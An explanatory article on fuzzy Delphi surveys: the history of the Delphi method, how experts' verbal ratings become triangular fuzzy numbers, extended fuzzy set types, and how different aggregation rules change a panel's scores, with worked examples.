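# Fuzzy Delphi and fuzzy group decision methods for technology forecasting and prioritisation

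## The Delphi method, fuzzy numbers and why they were joined

Fuzzy Delphi is a family of survey methods for turning experts' vague judgments into a forecast or a shortlist. Planners who want to know when a technology will reach the market, or which ten of fifty candidate technologies to fund, often have no data from which to calculate an answer, so they ask people who know the field. These experts tend to reply in words such as "fairly important" or ranges such as "some time in the 2030s". Researchers represent each reply as a fuzzy number, a range in which some values fit the reply better than others, and calculate with these numbers. Many then use fuzzy versions of standard decision methods to weight a set of criteria and rank the technologies against it. The approach combines the Delphi method, which came out of American defence research in the 1950s, with fuzzy set theory, which an electrical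 engineer published in 1965.

### A survey in rounds

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its work for the United States Air Force, took an early interest in making better use of expert advice. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) dates the decisive step to 1953, when Norman Dalkey and his RAND colleague Olaf Helmer began to question experts repeatedly and show them the group's opinion between rounds. They described the procedure in print in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), as a way to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. Dalkey thought the name misleading because it suggests an oracle, while the method uses questionnaires.

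They saw Delphi as an alternative to the committee. Dalkey argued that the person who talks most in a meeting sways the group, though talkativeness has very little to do with knowledge. He added that much of the talk serves private interests and that people tend to conform to the majority. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) lists four features that distinguish a Delphi survey, each of which removes part of the problem.

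- **Anonymity.** Panellists fill in their questionnaires privately, and nobody learns who gave which answer, so an idea cannot win on the rank of the person behind it.
- **Repeated rounds.** The organisers put the questions again, usually two or three times, and a panellist can have a change of mind without losing face.
- **Controlled feedback.** Between rounds the organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers, sometimes with the reasons that people with unusual answers gave for them.
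- **A statistical summary.** The group's answer is the mean or the median of the individual answers in the last round. No one has to negotiate a joint text.

Dalkey argued for trusting the median, the middle answer when all are put in order, because it is never further from the truth than at least half the panel's answers. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who answered at or below it, which is at least half the panel, is at least as far from the truth as the median is. The same reasoning applies if the truth lies below. Most experiments on whether the rounds improve on the median favour Delphi, though researchers have often run them with students.

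The Delphi method became famous through a technology forecast, the *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). Gordon and Helmer sent four questionnaires, about two months apart, to each of six panels, whose subjects ranged from automation to space travel; 82 people answered at least one. The panel on scientific breakthroughs began by listing inventions that seemed both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The organisers condensed the replies to 49 items and asked each expert how likely each item was to be achieved in each of several periods. From each expert's probabilities, they calculated the year by which the item had an even chance of having been achieved.

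For "reliable weather forecasts" the median of these years was 1975. The quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers, were 1972 and 1988. Gordon and Helmer counted this as a reasonable consensus and asked only that anyone who strongly disagreed explain why. Opinion on the repair of hereditary defects by genetic engineering was more scattered, with quartiles at 1982 and 2033, and they pursued it for two more rounds. The quartiles narrowed to 1989 and 2015, then to 1990 and 2010, while the median moved from 1993 to 2000 and stayed there. It is hard to tell how much of this change came from the feedback, because the organisers had also reworded questions and some panellists had joined or left.

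In their results, the gap between the quartiles was, on average, about as long as the time from the forecast to the median date, and the median fell only a third of the way from the lower quartile to the upper. An event with a median date of 2000, for example, would typically have quartiles near 1988 and 2024. Uncertainty about dates is skewed towards later ones, so any notation for it has to allow asymmetric ranges.

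### Fuzzy sets and triangular numbers

An ordinary set has a sharp boundary, so a thing is either in it or out of it. Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, observed in *Fuzzy Sets* (1965) that many of the classes people think with, such as tall men or numbers much greater than 1, have no such boundary. Zadeh proposed describing them with fuzzy sets, to which things belong to a degree between 0 and 1. A fuzzy set's membership function gives each thing its degree. For "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested a degree of 0 for the number 1, 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. Someone else might choose other figures, and Zadeh called such a description precise, "albeit subjective".

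The degrees look like probabilities, but they reflect doubt about where "much greater" begins, not about the size of 10. Zadeh held that fuzziness has nothing to do with chance, but defenders of probability have long disputed this.

Most fuzzy Delphi studies use one simple kind of fuzzy set, the triangular fuzzy number, written (l, m, u). Its membership is 1 at the middle value m and falls in a straight line to 0 at the lower value l and the upper value u:

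- for x between l and m, membership = (x − l) / (m − l);
- for x between m and u, membership = (u − x) / (u − m);
- everywhere else, membership = 0.

Suppose an expert, Anna, expects a new type of battery to reach the market in about 8 years, and certainly no sooner than 4 and no later than 18. Her answer is the triangular fuzzy number (4, 8, 18). The values 6 and 13 both have membership 0.5, since (6 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.5 and (18 − 13) / (18 − 8) = 0.5. The triangle stretches further towards later dates, as the RAND forecasts suggest it should.

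The alpha-cut of a fuzzy number is the interval of all values with membership of at least alpha, where alpha is above 0 and at most 1. For a triangular number, it runs from l + alpha × (m − l) to u − alpha × (u − m). Anna's alpha-cut at 0.5 is therefore the interval from 6 to 13. When alpha is 1, the cut is the single value 8, and as alpha drops towards 0, it widens towards the whole range from 4 to 18.

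Adding two triangular numbers means adding their corresponding corners, and multiplying one by a positive constant means multiplying each corner by that constant. If a second expert, Ben, answers (2, 6, 10), the average of the two experts' answers is therefore their sum multiplied by one half. Converting a fuzzy number to a single ordinary, or "crisp", number is called defuzzification. The most common method uses the centroid, the balance point of the triangle, which equals (l + m + u) / 3.

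| | Fuzzy number | Alpha-cut at 0.5 | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (4, 8, 18) | 6 to 13 | 10 |
| Ben | (2, 6, 10) | 4 to 8 | 6 |
| Sum | (6, 14, 28) | 10 to 21 | 16 |
| Half the sum | (3, 7, 14) | 5 to 10.5 | 8 |

The middle column shows why fuzzy numbers can be added corner by corner. At every level, the cut of the sum equals the sum of the cuts, as in 6 + 4 = 10 and 13 + 8 = 21. Multiplying two fuzzy numbers corner by corner gives only an approximation. The product of (1, 2, 3) with itself has corners 1, 4 and 9, but its sides are curved, so it is not the triangle (1, 4, 9). Its alpha-cut at 0.5 runs from 2.25 to 6.25, while the triangle's runs from 2.5 to 6.5.

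In the last column of the table, the average answer has a centroid of 8. Replacing Anna's answer with 10 and Ben's with 6 at the start, then averaging those two ordinary numbers, also gives 8. With plain averaging and the centroid, fuzzy arithmetic doesn't change the final figure. It makes a difference only if the analyst keeps the width of the result, or combines or defuzzifies the answers by some other rule.

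### One date for a gradual change

The RAND procedure ended with each expert giving a single year, even for developments that happen gradually. Weather forecasts, for example, get a little better every year, and no one can say exactly when they become reliable. Gordon and Helmer saw this fault in their own questionnaire and wrote that in several cases they had asked for a specific date for something that was "inherently a matter of gradual development". Fuzzy sets were later brought into Delphi because of a broader complaint that experts with vague opinions have to give precise answers, which the organisers then treat as if the precision were real.

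Gordon and Helmer's own remedy was to word the questions more precisely. One item for the automation panel first described machine intelligence loosely, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". The organisers changed it to a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the quartiles were 1985 and 2025. When they added that "understands" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions, the quartiles moved to 1984 and 2000. They were pleased with this example but could not report that the remedy generally worked, and they knew that questions drafted like contracts put respondents off.

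The opposite remedy is to use fuzzy sets, which leave the word "reliable" vague and allow the answer to be vague too. A year can then have, for example, a membership of 0.3 in the set of years when forecasts are reliable. This fits Zadeh's idea closely, since the doubt is about where a class begins.

The argument is weaker when the event is clearly defined, such as the first commercial flight of a new aircraft, and the expert is unsure only of the date. Probabilities can express that kind of doubt well. The RAND experts gave probabilities for each period, and some panels also named the year by which they felt 90 percent confident the event would have happened. Organisers of later surveys often dropped these refinements. Rowe and Wright note that panellists frequently supply a single statistic, such as the date with a 50 percent chance. The complaint therefore applies more to Delphi as people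 commonly run it than to the original design.

RAND issued Gordon and Helmer's Delphi forecast in September 1964 and, a month later, a memorandum on pattern classification in which Zadeh and two co-authors used fuzzy sets. Combining the two ideas took much longer. Murray, Pipino and van Gigch (1985) published a five-page account of a pilot study that used the Delphi method together with fuzzy sets, having presented an earlier version at a conference on systems science in Hawaii in 1982. They regarded ambiguity as a serious shortcoming that Delphi had had since its invention. They made it a prominent part of the exercise, rather than trying to remove it, to learn how people handle ambiguity when they do so deliberately. The pilot was therefore a study of how people answer and was not designed to find out whether fuzzy answers make better forecasts.

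Kaufmann and Gupta (1988) gave a chapter of their textbook, *Fuzzy mathematical models in engineering and management science*, to the "Fuzzy Delphi Method" in forecasting and decision making. In *The Max-Min Delphi Method and Fuzzy Delphi Method via Fuzzy Integration*, Ishikawa et al. (1993) published two algorithms for forecasting the period in which a development becomes attainable, and tried them on two questions alongside an ordinary Delphi survey.

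By then, researchers had a second motive besides the worry about vagueness. Repeated surveys take time and money, and people stop replying. In a conference paper of the same year, *The new fuzzy Delphi methods*, Ishikawa (1993) recommended the fuzzy version because it needs fewer rounds. Ishikawa et al. went further and sought to remove the influence of feedback, to obtain natural answers that had not converged. With only one round, the method loses two of the four features by which Rowe and Wright define Delphi and becomes an anonymous survey with a fuzzy summary.

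Savings in time and cost have become the usual argument for fuzzy Delphi. Rodríguez-Salgado, Ollivier-Fierro and Valenzuela Lozoya (2024) recommend it on those grounds in *Características del Método Delphi Difuso como Extensión del Enfoque Delphi*, a Spanish-language introduction for management students that traces the method to the 1993 work. They also repeat the older complaint that expert opinion is hard to translate into plain numbers. They present fuzzy Delphi as a companion to methods for choosing between options on several criteria, which is how it now often appears in studies of technology.

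### The steps of a typical study

A forecast of a single date ends at step 3 below, while a study meant to guide spending may use all five.

1. **Express the answers as fuzzy numbers.** Experts either give a range of years, as Anna and Ben did, or choose from a linguistic scale, a list of words to which the researchers have assigned fuzzy numbers in advance. On the scale that Rodríguez-Salgado and colleagues print, "important" stands for (0.4, 0.6, 0.8) and "neutral" for (0.2, 0.4, 0.6).
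2. **Combine them.** An aggregation rule turns the panel's answers into one fuzzy number for each question. The corner-by-corner average is one such rule among several.
3. **Forecast or screen.** For a question about timing, the researchers read a date or a period off the combined answer. For a long list of technologies or criteria, they defuzzify each item's score and drop the items that fall below a cut-off.
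4. **Weight the criteria.** Experts compare the surviving criteria two at a time, for example cost against safety, and the researchers derive weights from the comparisons. The usual tool is fuzzy AHP, a fuzzy form of the analytic hierarchy process.
5. **Rank the options.** Experts rate each technology on each criterion, and the researchers merge ratings and weights into a ranking. In fuzzy TOPSIS, a common choice, a technology scores well if it lies close to an imaginary ideal option and far from an imaginary worst one.

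## How experts' words become fuzzy numbers

Each expert's answer has to become a fuzzy number before the panel's answers can be combined. A range of years, like the one Anna gave for her battery, is already close to a fuzzy number. Importance and promise have no natural unit like years, so fuzzy Delphi studies usually ask the expert to choose a word on a linguistic scale.

### Building a scale

Researchers first choose the words experts will use for their ratings, deciding how many grades to offer and whether to include a neutral one. In *From blur to blueprint*, Rettenmeier, Möller and Sauer (2026) asked 13 experts to judge technologies for dismantling worn-out electric-car batteries. They chose seven grades, partly because of an old argument in psychology that people can handle about seven categories. They considered leaving out the neutral grade but kept it because earlier research had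 found that including one made little difference.

Each word then needs a triangle. The researchers put the peak at the value that the word fits best and the two ends where it stops fitting at all. A typical five-point scale on a range from 0 to 1 looks like this:

| Word | Triangle | Centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | (0, 0, 0.25) | 0.083 |
| Low | (0, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Medium | (0.25, 0.5, 0.75) | 0.5 |
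| High | (0.5, 0.75, 1) | 0.75 |
| Very high | (0.75, 1, 1) | 0.917 |

The researchers also decide how far neighbouring triangles overlap. Here each triangle ends where its neighbour peaks, so a value of 0.6 is "medium" to degree 0.6 and "high" to degree 0.4, and the degrees add up to 1 everywhere on the scale. Narrower triangles would leave some values with little or no membership in any word, while wider ones would make neighbouring words hard to tell apart.

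The scale stops at 0 and 1, so the lowest and highest words get only half a triangle, which shifts their centroids inwards. A panel that unanimously answers "very high" therefore scores 0.917 instead of 1. Moving from "medium" to "high" adds 0.25 to an expert's score, but moving from "high" to "very high" adds only 0.167.

### How much published scales differ

The seven triangles that Rettenmeier and colleagues used peak at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so the grades are closer together at the ends of the scale. "Extremely important" becomes (0.9, 1, 1), which is a quarter as wide as "somewhat important", (0.5, 0.7, 0.9). The scale therefore represents extreme opinions as the most precise.

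*Defining the multifaceted roles of dental academics*, a fuzzy Delphi study of university dentists' work, uses five triangles that are equally spaced but lopsided, with "strongly agree" peaking at 0.8 and the neutral answer at 0.4. Rodríguez-Salgado and colleagues print the same triangles for "important" and "neutral".

Shahriar, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Internet of Things Adoption Challenges in Manufacturing Firms*, asked 16 experts what keeps Bangladeshi factories from adopting networked sensors and machines. Their scale has ten grades covering 0 to 10. "Very low" is (0, 0, 1) and "low" is (1, 2, 3), so the value 1 has membership 0 in both, and no word on the scale describes it. The top grade, "extreme", is (10, 10, 10), which is the ordinary number 10. The paper describes the questionnaire as a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which does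 not match the ten grades.

| Scale | Lowest word | Middle word | Highest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale above | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.917 |
| Rettenmeier and colleagues, seven points | 0.033 | 0.5 | 0.967 |
| *Defining the multifaceted roles of dental academics*, five points | 0.067 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Shahriar and colleagues, ten points, divided by 10 | 0.033 | none | 1 |

The figures in the table are centroids. If every expert gives an item the top grade, its score will be between 0.8 and 1, depending on the scale. Using a cut-off from a study with a different scale can therefore lead to a different decision from the same answers.

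The same triangle can also stand for different words. Rettenmeier and colleagues assign (0.3, 0.5, 0.7) to "neither important nor unimportant". In *Validation of key components in designing a social skills training content*, a study of virtual-reality training for autistic young people, it means "neutral". In *Marine Waste Management* it means "agree", so an expert who agrees with a statement there gets the same score as an undecided expert in the other two studies. *Validating and prioritizing key indicators for blended MOOC implementation*, a study of online English courses, is internally inconsistent. The text gives (0.5, 0.7, 0.9), with a centroid of 0.7, as a possible triangle for "important", but the table gives (0.7, 0.9, 1), with a centroid of 0.867.

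Rettenmeier and colleagues say they chose triangular fuzzy numbers because they are simple and many earlier studies in their field had used them. They used the same seven triangles to rate the importance of a criterion and the performance of a technology, but with a different set of words for each. They did not base the shapes on how the 13 experts understood the words.

### What a tick tells the researcher

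Users of fuzzy Delphi often claim that the conversion captures something ordinary ratings miss. *Determinants of Learners' Continuance Intention in Informal Video Learning*, a study of people who learn from YouTube, contrasts triangular fuzzy numbers with the "rigid, crisp values" of conventional Delphi and says the method makes the final decision far more objective. The study of online English courses also says fuzzy numbers make rating scales less rigid.

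The main objection is that the researcher, not the expert, supplies the vagueness. In the virtual-reality study, the experts ticked one of seven ordinary points on an emailed form, and a spreadsheet template later turned the ticks into triangles. They would have filled in the same form if nobody had planned any fuzzy arithmetic. If Anna ticks "high" with complete confidence and Ben ticks it as a guess, both answers become (0.5, 0.75, 1). Since each word has its own triangle, anyone with the table can translate the triangles back into ticks, so the triangles hold no more information about the experts than the ticks did.

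The conversion can still change the result. Suppose three experts rate two technologies on the five-point scale above. The first technology gets "very high", "very high" and "medium", and the second gets "high", "high" and "very high". If the researcher numbers the words from 1 to 5, the technologies tie at 13. If the researcher averages the triangles and takes the centroid, the first scores 0.778 and the second 0.806. The second ranks higher only because the scale stops at 1, which cuts the "very high" triangle in half, and no expert expressed a view on that cutoff. Averaging the centroids as ordinary numbers gives the same result, as it did with Anna's and Ben's dates.

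Thomas Saaty, who devised the analytic hierarchy process, objected to fuzzy pairwise comparisons because the judgments are already fuzzy. A defender of linguistic scales can reply that a word such as "high" covers a range of values, which a triangular fuzzy number records and a single code does not. This defence is reasonable if the triangle matches what the experts mean by the word. Researchers can check the match by letting experts draw their own fuzzy numbers or by surveying people about the words.

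### Letting experts draw their answers

Hesketh, Pryor and Hesketh described the fuzzy rating scale in 1988. Respondents answer on a line, for example from 0 to 10, instead of choosing from a list of words. They first mark the interval of values that fit their answer fully, then a wider interval of values that fit it to some extent. Straight lines join the ends of the two intervals to form a trapezoidal fuzzy number, which looks like a triangle with a flat top. Someone who fully accepts the values from 6 to 7, and accepts nothing below 5 or above 8, has drawn (5, 6, 7, 8).

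*Descriptive analysis of responses to items in questionnaires*, by Lubiano, de la Rosa de Sáa and colleagues, compared this method with a Likert scale, a row of boxes from "disagree a lot" to "agree a lot". At a school in Oviedo, Spain, 69 pupils aged nine and ten answered nine questions about reading, mathematics and science, answering each one both on a four-point Likert scale and by drawing. Training took up to fifteen minutes. The pupils left more blanks on the Likert scale than on the drawn one.

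The drawings showed differences between pupils who had ticked the same box. For example, four pupils who ticked "disagree a little" for "My teacher is easy to understand" drew clearly different shapes. The average answer to "Mathematics is harder for me than any other subject" also differed between the two methods. The ticks, coded evenly from 0 to 10, averaged 5.89, which leans towards agreement, while the drawn answers averaged 4.59, towards disagreement.

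Lubiano and colleagues also measured diversity as the chance that two answers picked at random differ (the same pupil may be picked twice). This index was between 0.53 and 0.73 for the ticks and between 0.97 and 0.99 for the drawings. With 69 pupils it cannot exceed 0.986, so nearly every pupil drew a unique shape, as would happen on almost any finely divided scale. The higher figures for the drawings are weaker evidence than they look, because the index counts differences caused by an unsteady hand the same as real differences of opinion.

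Another of their results suggests that some of the added detail was noise. Two classes answered on computers and one on paper. On eight of the nine questions, the drawn answers differed more between computer and paper than between girls and boys, though differences between the classes may explain part of this.

The study also bears on the objection to linguistic scales. Lubiano and colleagues converted the ticks into standard triangles, as a fuzzy Delphi study would, and calculated how widely the answers to each question spread. Across the nine questions, the spread of the triangles had a correlation of 0.998 with the spread of the plain numeric codes, so the conversion added almost no information about which questions divided the class. The spread of the drawings had a correlation of 0.979 with that of the numeric codes, so drawing changed some averages but barely changed which questions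 pupils disagreed on.

The school study had no correct answers to check the drawings against. *Capturing richer information* (Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell, 2021) tested a simpler method on questions that had correct answers. Forty people, most of them connected with the University of Nottingham, answered by drawing an ellipse along a line, with a wider ellipse for a wider or less certain answer. In one part, participants looked at a chart of the life expectancy of eight kinds of pet, such as 15 to 20 years for a cat, and reproduced the ranges. The average correlation between the drawn and true ranges was 0.97 for the midpoints and 0.89 for the widths. People can therefore use width to report a range they know.

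Ellerby and colleagues distinguish an interval that is itself the answer, such as the numbers on the faces of a die, from one that expresses doubt about a single unknown value, such as the sum of the next roll of two dice. Participants handled the first kind well but were overconfident with the second, as people had been in many earlier experiments. For technology forecasting, this suggests that the range of dates an expert draws for a single event, such as a product launch, will probably be too narrow.

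### Surveying the words

Researchers can instead keep the tick boxes and ask a sample of respondents where on a scale a word such as "high" begins and ends, then build the fuzzy set from the replies. Ellerby and colleagues show one way to pool these intervals, in which a value's membership is the share of respondents whose interval contains it. If seven out of ten people include 0.7 in "high", 0.7 has a membership of 0.7. This membership degree is based on a count, whereas Zadeh described such degrees as precise but subjective.

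Pooling hides differences in how people use the same word. Type-2 fuzzy sets, which Zadeh proposed in the 1970s, preserve these differences by making the degree of membership fuzzy too. The usual version is the interval type-2 set, which gives each value a range of membership degrees. The engineer Jerry Mendel is the researcher most associated with these sets and with building them from surveys of how people interpret words.

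Suppose, in a simplified case, that Anna's replies give the triangle (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) for "high" and Ben's give (0.6, 0.8, 1). The value 0.7 is then high to degree 1 for Anna but only to degree 0.5 for Ben. An interval type-2 set for "high" gives 0.7 the whole range of degrees from 0.5 to 1. At 0.85 the range is 0.25 to 0.75. Where both triangles give the same degree, as they do at 0.75, the range is a single degree.

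This answers half of the objection. The vagueness now comes from people who use the word, which a researcher who borrows triangles from an earlier paper cannot claim. But the survey only measures what the word means in general, so Anna's confident "high" and Ben's guess of "high" still become the same set. The survey also has to sample people who use the words as the panel does, since battery engineers and students may mean different things by "high".

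### Sets with more numbers in each answer

Other researchers have extended fuzzy sets by attaching more numbers to each judgment, and four of these extensions are common in studies of group decisions. Each example in the table is a possible judgment of how far a technology belongs to the set of "promising" ones.

| Extension | Definition | What the expert must add | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitionistic | A degree of membership and a degree of non-membership, with a sum of at most 1 | How far the technology is not promising; the remainder counts as hesitation | 0.6 and 0.3, leaving 0.1 |
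| Hesitant | Several possible degrees of membership | Every degree that the expert cannot choose between | 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8 |
| Pythagorean | Membership and non-membership, with squares that add up to at most 1 | The same two degrees, with more freedom in combining them | 0.8 and 0.5 |
| Spherical | Membership, non-membership and hesitancy, with squares that add up to at most 1 | A separate figure for hesitancy | 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 |

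The Pythagorean example would break the intuitionistic rule, because 0.8 and 0.5 add to 1.3, but their squares add to only 0.89. Fermatean sets use cubes instead. In *Risk assessment based on a new decision-making approach with fermatean fuzzy sets*, Biderci and Guneri ranked the hazards of a plastic-moulding machine using a version in which both degrees are intervals. They argue that the wider range of permitted degrees lets experts express uncertainty and hesitation more finely.

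That benefit depends on the expert supplying the numbers. If the researchers offer the word "high" and decide in advance that it stands for 0.8 and 0.5, the expert has again only ticked a box, and the objection applies to more invented numbers than before.

Variants of the fuzzy set have multiplied. The introduction to *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (Fujita and Smarandache, 2026) lists ten models beyond the ordinary fuzzy set, including "PentaPartitioned Neutrosophic Sets". An earlier historical account by Bustince and colleagues listed 21 types.

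### How many of these sets are new

Klement and Mesiar (2018), in *L-Fuzzy Sets and Isomorphic Lattices*, argue that several of these sets are the same structure under different names. Their proof covers sets that give each element a pair of numbers. For example, squaring both degrees in the Pythagorean answer (0.8, 0.5) gives (0.64, 0.25), which is a valid intuitionistic answer. Subtracting the second number from 1 then turns the pair into the interval from 0.64 to 0.75. This is an answer in an interval-valued fuzzy set, a structure that several mathematicians had proposed by the mid-1970s.

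Both steps are reversible, and both preserve the order of answers, in which one answer ranks at least as high as another if its membership is no lower and its non-membership no higher. A theorem that depends only on this order therefore holds for all three kinds of set if it holds for one. Klement and Mesiar complain that researchers keep re-proving such theorems. They call "Pythagorean" a "fantasy name with no meaning whatsoever" and want researchers to drop it.

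The same arithmetic works for newer types of fuzzy set. Cubing both degrees turns a Fermatean answer into an intuitionistic one. Squaring all three degrees turns a spherical answer into a picture fuzzy one. Cuong and Kreinovich proposed picture fuzzy sets in 2013, modelling them on an election in which people may vote for a candidate, vote against, abstain or stay away.

Klement and Mesiar found, however, that sets with three degrees are not all equivalent, because different ways of ordering the triples produce different structures. They also accept that equivalent structures can be worth distinguishing if they have different meanings, and give the arithmetic and geometric means as an example.

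Translating between Pythagorean and intuitionistic fuzzy sets preserves the order of membership degrees but not their averages. The plain average of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.5, but the square root of the average of their squares is 0.58. A Pythagorean study that averages in the second way can rank technologies differently from an intuitionistic one. Researchers could get the same change by choosing another averaging rule, without a new kind of set.

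Krassimir Atanassov introduced intuitionistic fuzzy sets in 1983. He chose the name because an item need not either belong or not belong to such a set, much as intuitionistic mathematics works without the law that every statement is either true or false. Critics pointed out that Zadeh's ordinary fuzzy sets already break that law, and that negating something twice in Atanassov's sets brings back the original, which intuitionistic logic does not allow in general. Atanassov defended the name in the published reply that Klement and Mesiar cite. The dispute does not affect the equivalence between his sets and interval-valued sets.

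The better argument for the extensions is Biderci and Guneri's practical one, that experts should be free to give the answers they want. An expert may well rate the evidence for a technology at 0.8 and the evidence against it at 0.5. An intuitionistic questionnaire would have to reject that answer, while a Pythagorean one accepts it and then treats it exactly as an intuitionistic one would treat 0.64 and 0.25. Researchers could test whether people use numbers this way by asking questions with known answers, as Ellerby and colleagues did with their ellipses.

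## How a panel's fuzzy answers are combined

Once every expert's answer is a fuzzy number, the researcher needs an aggregation rule to combine the answers. Suppose five experts rate how promising one technology is on the five-point scale from the previous section. Three tick "high", which is (0.5, 0.75, 1), one ticks "very high", (0.75, 1, 1), and one ticks "low", (0, 0.25, 0.5). Three published rules give this panel scores of 0.68, 0.55 and 0.76. If the study drops every technology that scores below 0.7, it keeps this one only under the third rule.

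### Three rules for the same five answers

The arithmetic mean averages each corner over the n experts:

- l = (l₁ + … + lₙ) / n, and the same for m and u.

Averaging the five answers gives l = (3 × 0.5 + 0.75 + 0) / 5 = 0.45, m = (3 × 0.75 + 1 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.70 and u = (3 × 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.90. The centroid of (0.45, 0.70, 0.90) is 0.68.

The min-max rule keeps the lowest l and the highest u that anyone gave. It puts the peak at the geometric mean of the middle values, which is the nth root of their product:

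- l = the smallest lᵢ, m = (m₁ × … × mₙ)^(1/n), u = the largest uᵢ.

Here l is 0, from the expert who ticked "low", and u is 1. The middle values multiply to 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.105, and the fifth root of that product is 0.64. The result is (0, 0.64, 1), with a centroid of 0.55.

In *Aggregation of fuzzy opinions under group decision making*, Hsu and Chen (1996) proposed similarity weighting, a four-step calculation that gives more weight to experts who agree with the rest of the panel.

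1. For each pair of experts, divide the area that their two fuzzy numbers share by the area that they cover together. Identical answers score 1, and answers that do not overlap score 0.
2. For each expert, average these scores over the other experts.
3. Divide each expert's average by the sum of all the averages. This gives weights that add up to 1.
4. Take the weighted mean of the corners.

The "high" triangle has an area of 0.25 and the "very high" triangle has an area of 0.125. They share a triangle of area 0.0625, so together they cover 0.25 + 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.3125, and their agreement is 0.0625 / 0.3125 = 0.2. The "low" triangle ends at 0.5, where "high" begins, so it shares no area with any other answer.

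| Answer | Average agreement with the other four | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| High (each of three experts) | (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 0.55 | 0.55 / 1.8 = 0.306 |
| Very high | (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 0.15 | 0.15 / 1.8 = 0.083 |
| Low | 0 | 0 |

The weighted mean is (0.52, 0.77, 1), with a centroid of 0.76. The three rules differ mostly in how they treat the "low" answer, as a second calculation without that expert shows.

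| Rule | All five experts | Centroid | Centroid without the "low" expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.45, 0.70, 0.90) | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Min-max | (0, 0.64, 1) | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Similarity weighting | (0.52, 0.77, 1) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

### The power of one low answer

Users of the min-max rule like it because it replaces several Delphi rounds with one. Chong, Adnan and Zin (2012), in *A Feasible Means of Methodological Advance From Delphi Methods*, describe the fuzzy Delphi method as a single round in which the geometric mean represents the consensus. Users also like that the group's triangle covers every expert's full range.

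The drawback is that one expert can set an end of the triangle. In the example, the "low" expert moves the centroid from 0.77 to 0.55, twice as far as under the arithmetic mean. Adding experts never narrows the range, however many agree, because a new answer can't raise l or lower u. *When Should We Switch from Interval Valued Fuzzy to Full Type 2*, a 2020 paper on type-2 sets, makes a related criticism, that an interval of expert opinion doesn't show that many experts share some of its values and few share others.

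Under this rule, a single expert can keep a technology below the cut-off. When one expert's l is 0 and another's u is 1, the centroid is (0 + m + 1) / 3, which is at most 0.67. If 99 experts tick "very high" and one ticks "low", the group's score is 0.66, and the technology fails a cut-off of 0.7.

The geometric mean also has the problem that a single zero makes the whole mean zero. If the dissenter ticks "very low", (0, 0, 0.25), instead of "low", the group's triangle becomes (0, 0, 1). Its peak is at 0, which all four other experts exclude, and its centroid drops to 0.33. The arithmetic mean of the same answers has a centroid of 0.65. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting the scale above zero, but Rettenmeier and colleagues and Shahriar and colleagues both used scales whose lowest word has its peak at 0.

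The geometric mean works well for pairwise comparisons. If one expert judges cost to be four times as important as safety and another judges the reverse, their judgments are 4 and 1/4. The geometric mean is 1, which sensibly treats the criteria as equal, while the arithmetic mean is 2.125, which favours whichever criterion the researcher names first. This argument does not apply to ratings of a single item on a scale from 0 to 1, because they are not ratios of this sort.

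### Weighting experts by agreement

Hsu and Chen see it as an advantage that similarity weighting gives less influence to estimates far from the others and produces a narrow result. In their example, three experts give the trapezoids (1, 2, 3, 4), (1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5) and (2, 2.5, 4, 6), and similarity weighting yields (1.519, 2.356, 3.519, 5.038), with an area of 2.34. A rule that covers the whole range of the answers yields (1, 2, 4, 6), with an area of 3.5. They call their procedure systematic and objective because nobody has to decide by hand whose opinion counts.

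Hsu and Chen did not intend the method for a panel like the five experts, though, because they require all the answers to overlap at some level of membership above zero. "Low" and "high" meet only at 0.5, where both have membership 0. Their reason is that if two experts answer (1, 2, 3, 4) and (7, 8, 9, 10), neither would accept a combined answer between 4 and 7. In such a case, they want the experts to resume discussion or obtain new information until their answers overlap. Under this rule, the five experts would get another round of questions instead of a score. The researcher gets 0.76 only by skipping the check, and the calculation can be done without it.

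Two years later, Chen (1998), in *Aggregating Fuzzy Opinions in the Group Decision-Making Environment*, treated the condition as a drawback because further questioning takes a lot of time. Chen measured agreement by distance instead of overlap. For answers on a scale from 0 to 1, agreement is 1 minus the average gap between corresponding corners, with the peak of a triangle counted twice. By this measure, "low" and "high" agree to degree 0.5. The expert who answered "low" gets a weight of 0.125, and the panel's result is (0.48, 0.73, 0.94), with a centroid of 0.72.

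Chen's formula penalises minority opinions less, but it brings back the difficulty that Hsu and Chen had tried to avoid. For their two experts, whose answers do not overlap, it gives each a weight of one half and returns (4, 5, 6, 7). This result covers exactly the gap between the two answers, where neither expert thinks the truth can lie. Lee (2001), in *Aggregation of fuzzy opinions under group decision making environment*, instead looked for the group answer with the smallest total weighted dissimilarity from the individual ones.

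An odder fault of similarity weighting is that a technology's score can fall when an expert rates it higher. Suppose the "low" expert switches to "medium", (0.25, 0.5, 0.75), and the other ratings stay the same. The score should rise, but under Hsu and Chen's formula it falls from 0.764 to 0.749. "Medium" overlaps slightly with "high", so the expert's weight rises from zero to 0.053 and their rating starts to lower the average. The same thing can happen when all answers overlap, as the method requires. If two experts answer (4, 5, 6) and a third answers (2.1, 3.1, 4.1), the group's peak is at 5.00. If the third expert then moves up to (3, 4, 5), the peak drops to 4.89. This cannot happen with the arithmetic mean or the min-max rule.

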